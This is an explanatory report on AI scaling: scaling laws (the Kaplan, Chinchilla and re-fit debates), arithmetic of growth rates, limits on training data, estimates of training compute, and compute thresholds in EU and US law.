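# How AI systems scale: ways of analysing growth in resources, capability, use and effects

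## What grows when AI systems scale

Scaling in artificial intelligence usually means building bigger systems, with larger models and more computing power and data. Our World in Data's *Scaling up* (2025) defines it this way and credits it, more than scientific breakthroughs, with much of the recent improvement in AI. But people also say "AI is scaling" to mean that models can do more, that more people use them, or that they are changing the economy and society. These four kinds of growth are connected, but they have different units and speeds, and a figure for one is weak evidence about another until someone has shown how one leads to the other.

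The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes growth in resources, capability, use and effects over the three years after OpenAI launched the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. The report is a review by more than 100 independent experts of evidence published before December 2025. Developers trained larger models, and companies were investing hundreds of billions of dollars in infrastructure. Leading systems began to pass professional licensing exams in law and medicine, which they could not reliably do when ChatGPT appeared. Almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI. The effects are harder to sum up. Some studies found that software developers with AI assistants finished certain tasks 20–30% faster. Early evidence showed no effect on overall employment, but some signs of weaker demand for early-career workers in exposed occupations such as writing. On this evidence,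 the claim that AI was scaling fast at the end of 2025 was right for spending, exam performance and users, but at best premature for total employment.

### Inside a training run

A language model is a program that produces text by predicting what comes next. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, and their count is written N. GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, has 175 billion parameters, which take up about 700 gigabytes at four bytes each.

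The model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. USCC's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026), a guide for the US Congress, gives the example of "unbelievable", which might become "un", "believe" and "able". On average, three English words make about four tokens. D stands for the number of training tokens. Our World in Data gives estimates of 4 billion for GPT-2 (2019) and almost 13 trillion for GPT-4 (2023). The GPT-4 figure is more than 2,000 times the text of the English Wikipedia.

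Training compute, written C, is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that training takes. It is easily confused with chip speed, which is measured in operations per second. In an example from *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), an Nvidia A100 chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. The largest training run known to Our World in Data in January 2025 took about 5 × 10^25 operations. Ten thousand A100s would need half a year to perform that many at their rated speed, and longer in practice because chips seldom reach it.

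Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Pretraining loss is the model's average error when it predicts unseen text, so lower is better. Later, in reinforcement learning (RL), developers reward the model for good answers or completed tasks. The reward may be based on human preferences or on an automated check, such as whether a piece of code works. Inference means running the trained model to produce output. "Reasoning" models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which takes extra compute at inference. A company that reports spending more on compute may therefore be spending it on pretraining, RL or inference, which may have different results.

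### From resources to effects

The four kinds of growth fit on a chain, with prediction error as an extra step near the start:

resources → loss → capability → use → effects

Each step from resources to capability, use and effects is an empirical question. More resources generally lower a model's loss, and scaling laws are formulas fitted to data to describe by how much. It is less clear how a lower loss leads to particular abilities. Small language models failed to add three-digit numbers, while models above a certain size succeeded. Some researchers attribute this apparent jump to how the tests were scored, since a test that gives no credit for a nearly correct sum hides gradual improvement.

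A capable model does not automatically become widely used. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, distinguishes between when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that built it, and when it becomes part of common products. Law, regulation or strategy can delay the move from one to the other. Use can also grow without new training, because a company can run more copies of a model it already has. *AI scaling*, by the research group Epoch AI, put one year's growth in the capacity to run AI agents at 4.6 times in November 2026, compared with 2.6 times for computing capacity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) points out that the number of copies is a poor guide to how much useful work they do. Copies may need local information, tools and permissions, and a weakness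 in one is likely to be present in all.

The step from use to effects may be the slowest. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads through the cloud almost at once, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. Fast adoption does not show how soon productivity will rise, however. Sarma and colleagues also argue that two forecasts with very different dates may both be right. A computer scientist might expect artificial general intelligence (AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people) by 2030, while an economist expects no major effect on labour until 2045, because computer scientists usually forecast when the capability will arrive and economists when it will transform the economy.

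The chain also has loops. Revenue from users pays for the next training run, and AI systems now do some of the research that improves AI. Even a developer with full access to its own records has to investigate how the connections work. Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the AI company Anthropic published measurements of its own development process, partly in the hope of relating inputs such as compute to outputs such as capability.

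### What a lens is

A lens is a choice of which growing quantity to follow. It has three parts: the quantity, the relation that people assume drives it or gives it meaning, and what someone using the lens would forecast and regulate.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, forecast how a slowdown in compute would affect the time horizon, which is the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. They assume that the time horizon depends on training compute and algorithms, and that investment in compute also helps improve algorithms. The forecast depends on this assumed relation, so a reader who rejects it could accept every measurement in the paper and still reject the forecast.

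Other lenses have the same parts:

| Quantity followed | Relation assumed | What one would forecast | What one would regulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Larger training runs give more capable models | Budgets, chip supply, size of the largest runs | Models trained above a set amount of compute |
| Measured capability | Test results reflect what a model can do in practice | When models will reach a given level | Models above that level |
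| Users or volume of use | Wider use raises the stakes when a model fails | Adoption and demand for inference | Services with very many users |
| Effects on society | Use changes productivity, jobs and institutions | Wages, employment, output | Particular uses and the harm they do |

Lawmakers have considered more than one kind of growth. Annex XIII of the EU AI Act, which helps the European Commission decide whether a model poses systemic risk, lists parameters, the size of the data set in tokens, training compute, and the kinds of input and output a model handles. It also lists capabilities and reach, and presumes a large reach once a model has 10,000 registered business users in the Union. Proposals also combine kinds of growth. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* recommends that the US government measure capability with a single index and use it to adjust rules on how companies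 allocate their compute.

Some authors use the word "lens" more broadly. *Limits to AI Growth* (2025) examines scaling through technical, economic, ecological and social lenses. Each covers several quantities. The ecological lens, for example, covers energy, water and carbon emissions, which need not grow at the same rate.

### The arithmetic of growth

Growth in AI is often so fast that percentages become awkward, and writers use multiples per year, doubling times or orders of magnitude instead. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. If a quantity multiplies by g each year, it gains log g orders of magnitude a year (logarithms to base 10), and its doubling time in months is

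12 × log 2 / log g

A quantity that grows fivefold a year doubles in 12 × 0.301 / 0.699, or about 5.2 months. One that grows threefold a year doubles in 12 × 0.301 / 0.477, or about 7.6 months. The growth rate for data sets comes from Our World in Data, and the other rates here come from Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year | Years to grow 1,000-fold |
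|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute of frontier language models, since 2020 | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 | 4.3 |
| Data sets for language models, since 2010 | 3× | 7.6 months | 0.48 | 6.3 |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× | 9 months | 0.40 | 7.5 |
| AI chip performance per dollar, since 2023 | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 0.17 | 17 |

Small differences in the growth rate compound. Heim and Koessler estimate that training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010, doubling every six months, while Epoch AI's figure is fivefold. Over five years, the first rate multiplies compute by 1,024 and the second by 3,125. The choice of start and end points matters at least as much. Training data grew 3,250-fold in the four years from GPT-2 to GPT-4, or about 7.5-fold a year. This is well over double the long-run trend in the table, but it compares only two of one company's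 best-known models, which is too few to establish a trend.

A logarithmic chart spaces 1, 10, 100 and 1,000 evenly along its vertical axis, so that equal distances mean equal multiplication. Exponential growth has the form y = a × g^t, where t is time and a is the starting value. Taking logarithms gives log y = log a + t × log g, which is the equation of a straight line, with the growth rate as its slope. A line that flattens on such a chart means slower growth in proportion, even while the yearly additions get larger. The computing power of AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since. An ordinary chart would show a curve still getting steeper, and a logarithmic one shows the slowdown. (Growth that runs into a limit often follows an S-shaped logistic curve, whose early part is hard to tell from an exponential.)

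A power law has a formula similar to an exponential's, y = a × x^k, but the variable is the base and the exponent k is fixed. Each doubling of the input multiplies the result by the same factor, whereas in an exponential each added year does so. A power law appears as a straight line when both axes are logarithmic.

Suppose, for illustration, that loss follows a power law in compute with exponent k = −0.05. Doubling compute then cuts the loss by 3.4%, and a tenfold increase cuts it by 11%. Halving the loss takes 2^20 times the compute, or about a million times as much. If compute grows fivefold a year, the loss falls by about 8% a year. This improvement looks steady, but it lasts only until compute stops growing exponentially or better methods take over.

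Some quantities grow by addition. The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score per model, has risen at the frontier by about 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The index has no meaningful doubling time because its scale has no natural zero. Whether 14 points is a lot depends on what frontier models can do at the end of the year that they could not do at the start.

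### Four tests for any lens

Some quantities are easier for outsiders to measure than others. Heim and Koessler note that a cloud provider can check how much compute a customer used without seeing how the model works. Much else about development stays private, especially for systems that companies use only internally. Quantities also differ in when they can be measured. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, while a capability test needs a model to test and an effect on wages may take years to show up in statistics. Even a simple count needs a rule about what to include. Heim and Koessler would count only pretraining compute, whereas the EU's legislators also wanted to include fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

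One way to judge a quantity is by whether it predicts what people care about. Under *Recital 111* of the EU AI Act, thresholds should be "strong predictors" of a model's capabilities and systemic risk, which is a demanding standard. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict real-world usefulness or risk. People also care about different things, so a quantity that is useful to an investor may be of little use to a ministry of labour.

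Some measures of AI scale can be gamed. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Parameter counts are easy to game because a developer can prune parameters from a finished model without necessarily making it less capable. Benchmark scores can be gamed in both directions. A company that wants customers has reason to raise its scores, for instance by training on the test questions, and a company that wants to stay under a legal limit has reason to make its model underperform. The AI Futures Project suggests keeping some benchmarks private for this reason.

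A measure of scale designed around one set of training methods may quickly need new definitions when those methods change. When the EU drafted its AI Act, pretraining accounted for 90–99% of total training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on reinforcement learning for reasoning, on synthetic data, and on distillation, which trains one model on the output of another. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research service, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) write that their recommendations would probably have been different a year earlier.

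## How prediction error falls with model size, data and compute

Researchers have measured the step from resources to loss more precisely than any later step between resources and effects. A scaling law fitted to small training runs can predict the loss of larger ones. Developers need these predictions because a frontier run costs too much to repeat with different settings.

To measure loss, researchers show a model real text and record the probability it assigns to each actual next token. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) gives the example "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words, and its score depends on the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of these probabilities, averaged over all tokens, so perfect prediction would give a loss of zero. A loss of 1.94 means a typical probability of e^−1.94,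 or about 14%.

### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, ranging in size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. The loss, a measure of prediction error, followed a power law in parameters, in data and in compute, as long as the other two were not in short supply. The exponents were small, at 0.076 for parameters, 0.095 for data and 0.050 for compute. Doubling the parameters cut the loss by 5%. The shape of the model had little effect. A network with 6 layers came within 3% of the loss of a similarly large one with 48. Developers could therefore expect better predictions from a larger model without changing its design.

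Kaplan and colleagues also gave a simple rule for the cost of training:

C ≈ 6ND

When a model makes a prediction, it performs one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about twice as many operations, bringing the total to about six per parameter per token. With a fixed amount of compute, a developer who wants a larger model must therefore train it on fewer tokens.

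Kaplan and colleagues concluded that most extra compute should go into making models larger. They found that the best number of parameters grew with compute C as C^0.73 and the best number of training tokens as C^0.27. With 1,000 times the compute, the best model would therefore have about 155 times as many parameters and train on about 6.5 times as many tokens. This advice influenced the size of GPT-3 and several later models. Developers kept making models larger but trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens.

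Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind reached a different answer in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, and found that model size and training data should grow in equal proportion. With a thousand times as much compute, each should be about 32 times as large. To test this, they trained a model called Chinchilla with the same compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters instead of Gopher's 280 billion, and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens instead of 300 billion. It did better on nearly every test and, because it was smaller, took less compute to run.

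### Why the two studies disagreed

Hoffmann and colleagues suspected the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. Developers usually lower it as a run goes on, and Kaplan and colleagues had used one long schedule for runs of every length. Porian, Wortsman and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models*, tested this explanation. They reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected one difference after another, using over 900 training runs in all. On one of their two data sets, the exponent for the best model size changed as follows:

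| Setup | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close copy of the 2020 setup | 0.84 |
| Also counting the compute used by the model's last layer | 0.71 |
| Also shortening the warm-up for small models | 0.60 |
| Also lowering the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser to each model size, with no lowering of the learning rate | 0.50 |

Kaplan and colleagues had also measured 0.88, then corrected it to 0.73 to account for batch size. The learning-rate schedule, which Hoffmann and colleagues suspected was the cause, made little difference. Warm-up, the opening phase of a run in which the learning rate rises from zero, mattered much more. In 2020 it lasted 1.57 billion tokens, so small models needed extra data just to get past it. This made the need for data seem to grow slowly with compute.

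Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute most of the difference between the two results to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters. Kaplan's team left out the embeddings, which turn tokens into lists of numbers the network can work with. Embeddings are a negligible share of a large model's parameters, but they make up about half the total in a model with 10 million other parameters. Pearce and Song used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models in the size range of the 2020 study and left out the embeddings, as that study had. They got an exponent between 0.74 and 0.78.

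The two explanations differ on how much parameter counting matters; in Porian and colleagues' experiments, it accounts for well under half of the gap. But both trace the 2020 exponent to peculiarities of small models, and both find equal scaling after correcting for them. Although the 2020 power laws fitted their own data very well, they led developers to build models too large for the compute they had.

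### The formula and the best split

Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their runs in one formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the irreducible loss, the error that would remain for an ideal predictor. It is above zero because many sentences could reasonably continue in several ways. A/N^a is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^b is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, and a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow. All five constants come from fitting the formula to measured losses, and they depend on the text, the tokenizer (the program that cuts text into tokens) and the training method.

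The best split for a budget C follows from the formula in a few steps. Since C = 6ND, the number of tokens is D = C/(6N). Substituting this leaves N as the only unknown:

L = E + A × N^(−a) + B × (6N/C)^b

At the lowest loss, the derivative with respect to N is zero:

−aA × N^(−a−1) + bB × (6/C)^b × N^(b−1) = 0

Multiplying by N and putting D back in gives a simple condition:

aA/N^a = bB/D^b

In other words, the budget is well spent when 1% more parameters would lower the loss by as much as 1% more tokens. Solving for N and D gives

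N = G × (C/6)^(b/(a+b)) and D = (1/G) × (C/6)^(a/(a+b)), where G = (aA/bB)^(1/(a+b))

If a and b are equal, both exponents are one half, so model size and data grow at the same rate as compute increases. When compute is split optimally between them, the loss above E falls as C^(−ab/(a+b)).

### Two fits of the same experiments

Hoffmann and colleagues published the values E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28. For Chinchilla, the size penalty is 406.4/(7 × 10^10)^0.34, or 0.083, and the data penalty is 410.7/(1.4 × 10^12)^0.28, or 0.163. Adding both penalties to E gives 1.94.

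These values fail the test for a good split, however. For Chinchilla, aA/N^a is 0.028 and bB/D^b is 0.046, so the model should have been smaller and trained on more data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the training runs from a chart in the 2022 paper, reading each loss from the colour of its dot, and refitted the formula. They found that the values fail the test because the original fitting software had stopped before reaching the best ones, as one of the 2022 study's lead authors confirmed. Rounding b from 0.2849 added to the error, raising Chinchilla's predicted loss from 1.92 to 1.94.

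The new fit is E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, a = 0.3478 and b = 0.3658. The table compares the two fits for Chinchilla and for a model with ten times its compute, where parameters and tokens both grow by the same factor, to 221 billion and 4.4 trillion.

| Fit and model | E | Size penalty | Data penalty | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 fit, Chinchilla | 1.69 | 0.083 | 0.163 | 1.94 |
| 2022 fit, ten times the compute | 1.69 | 0.056 | 0.118 | 1.86 |
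| 2024 fit, Chinchilla | 1.82 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 2024 fit, ten times the compute | 1.82 | 0.055 | 0.049 | 1.92 |

With the 2024 values, the best model for Chinchilla's compute budget has 73 billion parameters and is trained on 1.34 trillion tokens, almost exactly what DeepMind built. Besiroglu and colleagues put the best ratio at around 20 tokens per parameter, while the original formula gives about 70. The re-fit therefore supported the main conclusion of 2022, which Hoffmann and colleagues had also reached by two other methods. But it showed that Hoffmann and colleagues had greatly overstated their precision. Their range of 0.454 to 0.455 for the model-size exponent would have taken some 600,000 training runs to establish. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) independently extracted the data from the chart and found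 a range more than forty times as wide, centred on about 0.50.

The re-fit also raised the floor from 1.69 to 1.82, which leaves less room for improvement. Chinchilla was 0.25 above the floor in the 2022 fit and 0.16 above it in the re-fit. Kaplan and colleagues had fitted no floor, so by their formula enough compute could halve any loss. With a floor of either 1.69 or 1.82, no amount of compute can halve a loss of 1.94.

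Ten times the compute lowers the loss from 1.94 to 1.86, a drop of less than 4% overall but 29% of the part above the floor. Small gains per token also multiply over a text. The typical probability of the right token rises from 14.4% to 15.5%, which makes a passage of 100 tokens about 1,300 times as probable. The average loss doesn't show where the gain came from, because it counts a comma as much as the decisive step of a proof. The same drop could reflect slightly better grammar everywhere or much better reasoning in a few places.

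### Three claims about falling loss

"Scaling works" can mean that loss falls predictably, that it will keep falling beyond the range of the experiments, or that a lower loss makes a model more useful. The evidence is strongest that loss falls predictably within the tested range. Several groups have found this with different text and training methods, and Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best split of compute between model size and data was nearly the same for web pages and computer code. These findings apply to models that see fresh text once, and each fitted relationship applies to one training method.

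Extrapolating beyond the fitted range is riskier. Kaplan and colleagues saw no bend in their curves but noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero. Hoffmann and colleagues saw a slight bend, but had only two large models, Gopher and Chinchilla, to check their formula against. *Skaling* (2026) measured how well the Chinchilla formula predicts training runs that weren't used to fit it. On one large set of runs, the formula's error was about three times as large far outside the fitted range as inside it. The new formula proposed in *Skaling* halved the error inside the range but barely reduced it far outside.

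The choice of small runs also affects how well a formula predicts loss. If every run uses 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data rise together, so a fit can hardly separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) reports that when formulas were fitted to runs at such fixed ratios, the Chinchilla formula explained 78% of the variation in loss at other ratios, while the formula of Kaplan and colleagues explained only 50%.

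In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave evidence that loss has kept falling at the frontier. On the company's internal code, loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model, so pretraining was clearly still producing improvements. These figures are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94, because the test text and the tokenizer are different. The chart plots loss against dates, but Raschka would like to see it plotted against training compute. Without that plot, nobody outside OpenAI can tell how much of the fall came from larger runs along a known curve and how much from better methods.

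Loss predicts usefulness only roughly. Chinchilla's loss was only about 0.06 below Gopher's by the 2022 formula, and 0.03 below by the re-fit. Yet Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0%. Chinchilla also had a better optimiser, so the split between size and data may not explain the whole gain. It did worse than Gopher in four subjects, including college mathematics, where it scored 32% against Gopher's 37%. The two models produced toxic text about equally often.

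Models can also become more useful while their loss barely changes. thezvi, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's loss changed little in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the models became far more capable. Most of that gain came from post-training and from reasoning before answering, neither of which improves next-token prediction. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports that groundbreaking results in mathematics began when the company moved to the model that scored 0.76. thezvi accepts this account but doubts that it shows cause and effect, since everything else about the models was improving too.

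Even careful authors move quickly from claims about loss to claims about capability. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), says that scaling laws have predicted well how capabilities improve with compute, at least over a limited range. It cites Kaplan and colleagues, who measured loss rather than capabilities.

### Running short of text

The Chinchilla formula assumes that a developer can always get more fresh text. In *Will we run out of data?* (2022; figures from the 2024 revision), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated that the indexed web holds about 510 trillion tokens (range 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion). They judged 10–40% of web text good enough to train on, and estimated that reusing it could be equivalent to having up to five times as much. These adjustments left the equivalent of about 400 trillion tokens. At 20 tokens per parameter,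 that is enough to train a model with 20 trillion parameters, which would take about 5 × 10^28 operations, a thousand times as many as the largest run known in January 2025.

Villalobos and colleagues expected training sets to reach this limit in 2028, with a range of 2026 to 2032. Their estimate of the stock also has a wide range, but because training sets were growing 2.4-fold a year, a sixteenfold difference in the stock shifts the date by only about three years. Developers who train small models for longer, because many people will use them, reach the limit sooner.

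Later estimates of the supply of text are no more encouraging. Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, estimate that web text grows by 3% a year, while pretraining compute grows fourfold. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) adds that some kinds of text are especially scarce, including good code, mathematics, medical data and languages other than English.

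A developer can use the same text more than once. In a formula that Muennighoff and colleagues proposed in 2023, U unique tokens repeated R times after the first pass are worth

U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

fresh tokens, where R* is a fitted constant. Each repeat adds less than the one before, and the total never exceeds U × (1 + R*). *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) describes this ceiling.

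Kim and colleagues found that repeating data too many times can increase the loss, not just stop reducing it. This happened when they trained a 300-million-parameter model on 200 million tokens, because the model was memorising its training text. Muennighoff and colleagues had left most runs of this kind out of their fit. A common rule of thumb allows about four passes over the data, but *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) projects that this holds only for models of around 3 billion parameters, and that larger models should repeat their data less. If so, repetition helps least for frontier models, which need the most text.

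Better training methods may also reduce the amount of data a model needs. Kim and colleagues used a much stronger penalty on large parameter values, about 30 times the usual setting, and averaged the predictions of several separately trained models. They estimate that the ordinary method would need about five times as much data to match the result, even with unlimited compute. They expect the advantage to last with more data, but their estimate is for 200 million tokens, one seven-thousandth of what Chinchilla used, so this is a very long extrapolation.

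Data scarcity also changes the best split of compute between model size and training data. In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) notes that the Chinchilla formula cannot represent memorisation or distinguish unique tokens from repeated ones. Bryant's replacement gives the Chinchilla split when data is free, but favours more passes over a smaller set of text as data becomes more expensive.

Models can also write training text, and Epoch AI thinks developers may plausibly use larger models for this. *Will LLMs Scaling Hit the Wall?* (2025) objects that nobody can reliably check the quality of such text on open-ended subjects, and that it is less varied than human language. The objection is weaker for mathematics and code, where a program can check many answers. Genewein and colleagues think that data from models acting in simulations and in the real world may let developers overcome the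 shortage fairly smoothly. But constants fitted to human text will not reliably predict the loss of a model trained mostly on other data. As of November 2026, no data shortage had stopped progress at OpenAI, where loss fell steeply that year. The company attributes the fall mainly to long-term research and investment in compute.

### Forecasting a planned run

A developer can use a scaling law to predict the loss of a planned model before paying to train it. The developer trains a series of small models, fits the law's constants for its own data and methods, and puts the planned N and D into the formula. The prediction is most reliable when the small runs cover a range of token-to-parameter ratios and the large run uses the same recipe with mostly unrepeated text. The developer can also use the formula to estimate how much a different split of compute between N and D, or a smaller budget,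 would raise the loss.

Outsiders can seldom do the same, because they lack the constants and often N and D too. Even published losses are hard to compare between companies. Microsoft could report a loss of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's scale only because it uses the same tokenizer as OpenAI and OpenAI let it use the test text.

A developer's loss forecast is useful for governance mainly because, unlike the results of a capability test, it exists before training begins. Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68–0.70, without knowing which ones, and wants developers to agree on how to evaluate such models before anyone uses them. A regulator that received the forecast could use the months of training to prepare tests and security measures, though it would have to prepare for a broad range of abilities. If the final loss were far lower than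 predicted, the small runs would have been a poor guide to the large one, and the regulator would have good reason to ask for more testing before release.

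## Training compute as a measure of progress and a legal threshold

Outsiders can seldom compare the losses of different companies' models, and researchers and lawmakers have mostly followed training compute instead. It sums up a training run in one number, which a developer knows roughly before training starts and outsiders can estimate afterwards. Governments can also restrict access to the chips, because few suppliers make them. *The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) describes how this became American policy. Ben Buchanan, who called data, algorithms and compute the "AI Triad", argued that concentrated chip production and the ability to control exports made compute an unusually durable advantage for the United States. He thought data was overrated as a choke point.

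### Estimating a training run

The usual estimate multiplies four quantities:

C = number of chips × operations per second per chip × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the speed that chips reach in practice as a share of their rated speed. Suppose a developer trains a model for 90 days on 100,000 chips, each rated at 10^15 operations per second, with 40% utilisation. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds, so the training run uses 10^5 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 7.8 × 10^6, or about 3 × 10^26 operations.

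Outsiders could estimate GPT-4's training compute from a leak. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which suggests that OpenAI used around 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days. At 312 trillion operations per second per chip and 30–40% utilisation, that comes to 1.8–2.7 × 10^25 operations.

Without leaked figures, errors in an estimate of training compute multiply. Overestimating the number of chips, their utilisation and the length of the run by 30% each gives a total more than twice the true one. The rule C ≈ 6ND avoids this problem, but only for models whose size and amount of training data are public.

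### More chips, better chips and longer runs

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold each year, with a 90% confidence interval of four- to sixfold. Developers have achieved this growth by using more chips, buying better ones and training for longer. The effects of these factors multiply, so each factor's share of the growth is the logarithm of its own yearly growth multiple divided by the logarithm of 5.

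| Source of growth | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| More chips (the remainder) | 2.2× | 48% |
| Better chips (performance per dollar) | 1.49× | 25% |
| Longer training runs | 1.4× | 21% |
| Higher utilisation | 1.1× | 6% |

Epoch AI measured the last three rates, and the figure for more chips is the remaining growth. The split is rough because the rates cover different periods. The utilisation trend comes from only 22 models, and Epoch AI left it out of its own breakdown. For the period since 2018, Epoch AI attributes about a third of the growth to longer runs, compared with 21% here.

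Training runs cannot keep getting longer, because a developer who trains for a very long time is stuck with the chips and methods available at the start. Epoch AI thinks runs of more than about nine months are not worthwhile. On current trends, frontier runs would reach that length around 2027 (90% confidence interval 2025 to 2029). If nothing else changed, growth in training compute would then slow from fivefold to about 3.6-fold a year.

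Buying chips faster could make up the difference only for a while. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*, the computing power of the hardware used for frontier training runs has grown about 2.4-fold a year, while the world's total stock of Nvidia computing power has grown 2.3-fold. To grow much faster than the total stock, training runs would have to take an ever larger share of the world's chips, including those now used to serve users.

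### When the largest runs stopped growing on schedule

OpenAI used to train each new GPT generation with roughly a hundred times the compute of the last. In late 2024 it began to look doubtful that this pattern would continue. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounts press reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were all disappointed with their recent large runs. SemiAnalysis disagreed about Anthropic, reporting that the unreleased Claude 3.5 Opus had improved as expected with scale, but that Anthropic preferred to use it to generate training data for the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Larger models also cost more to run. Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for Claude 3.0 Opus and $15 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

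OpenAI released the very large GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and many users found it disappointing. Josh You, an analyst at Epoch AI, believes that OpenAI itself considered it worse at coding than one of Anthropic's smaller models. GPT-5 followed that summer. If it had followed the pattern of earlier GPT models, it would have needed about 10^27 operations of pretraining, but Epoch AI estimates that it used less compute than GPT-4.5.

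According to Transformer, You's explanation starts with the supply of chips. OpenAI had around 500,000 at the start of 2025, and a run of 10^27 operations would have needed at least 200,000 of them. By the formula above, 200,000 chips rated at 10^15 operations per second would take almost five months at 40% utilisation. OpenAI also needed chips to serve its users and run experiments. Training models to reason was producing similar gains with much less compute. In You's view, the old schedule was also unsustainable, because a model 100 times larger every two years requires ten times more computing capacity each year.

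OpenAI's models improved in 2025 while its largest pretraining run shrank. xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, was still the largest training run known to Epoch AI in 2026, but testers did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Josh You expected no new run of 10^27 operations before 2027. According to thezvi, OpenAI's pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3.

### What Anthropic disclosed

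On 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 operations to train. Many had taken far less, according to ITHome, a Chinese technology news site. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, wrote the same day that outsiders had generally overestimated Claude's training compute. ITHome's *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* reports that he also said some of the models below 10^26 had advanced the frontier. These models used less than a fifth of Grok 4's compute.

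Recent growth rates rely partly on outside estimates, so the disclosure makes them less certain, but it concerns only one company. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors but does not know their figures. McCandlish credits better methods with much of the recent progress and still regards compute as an important foundation for AI research.

### Compute in law

Lawmakers have set limits on the compute used to train a model and on the performance of the chips themselves.

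| Rule | Trigger | Main duties | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Model trained with more than 10^25 operations | Notify the Commission, test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, protect the model from theft | Duties since 2 August 2025; Commission can impose fines since 2 August 2026 |
| California's SB 53 | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model, report critical safety incidents; large companies also publish and follow a safety framework | In force since 1 January 2026 |
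| New York's RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar to California's, plus a disclosure statement for large companies | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Model trained with more than 10^26 operations | Report to the federal government | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| US chip export controls (2022) | Chip's processing power and speed of connection to other chips | Obtain a licence before exporting | In force, with sales of some advanced chips to approved Chinese customers |

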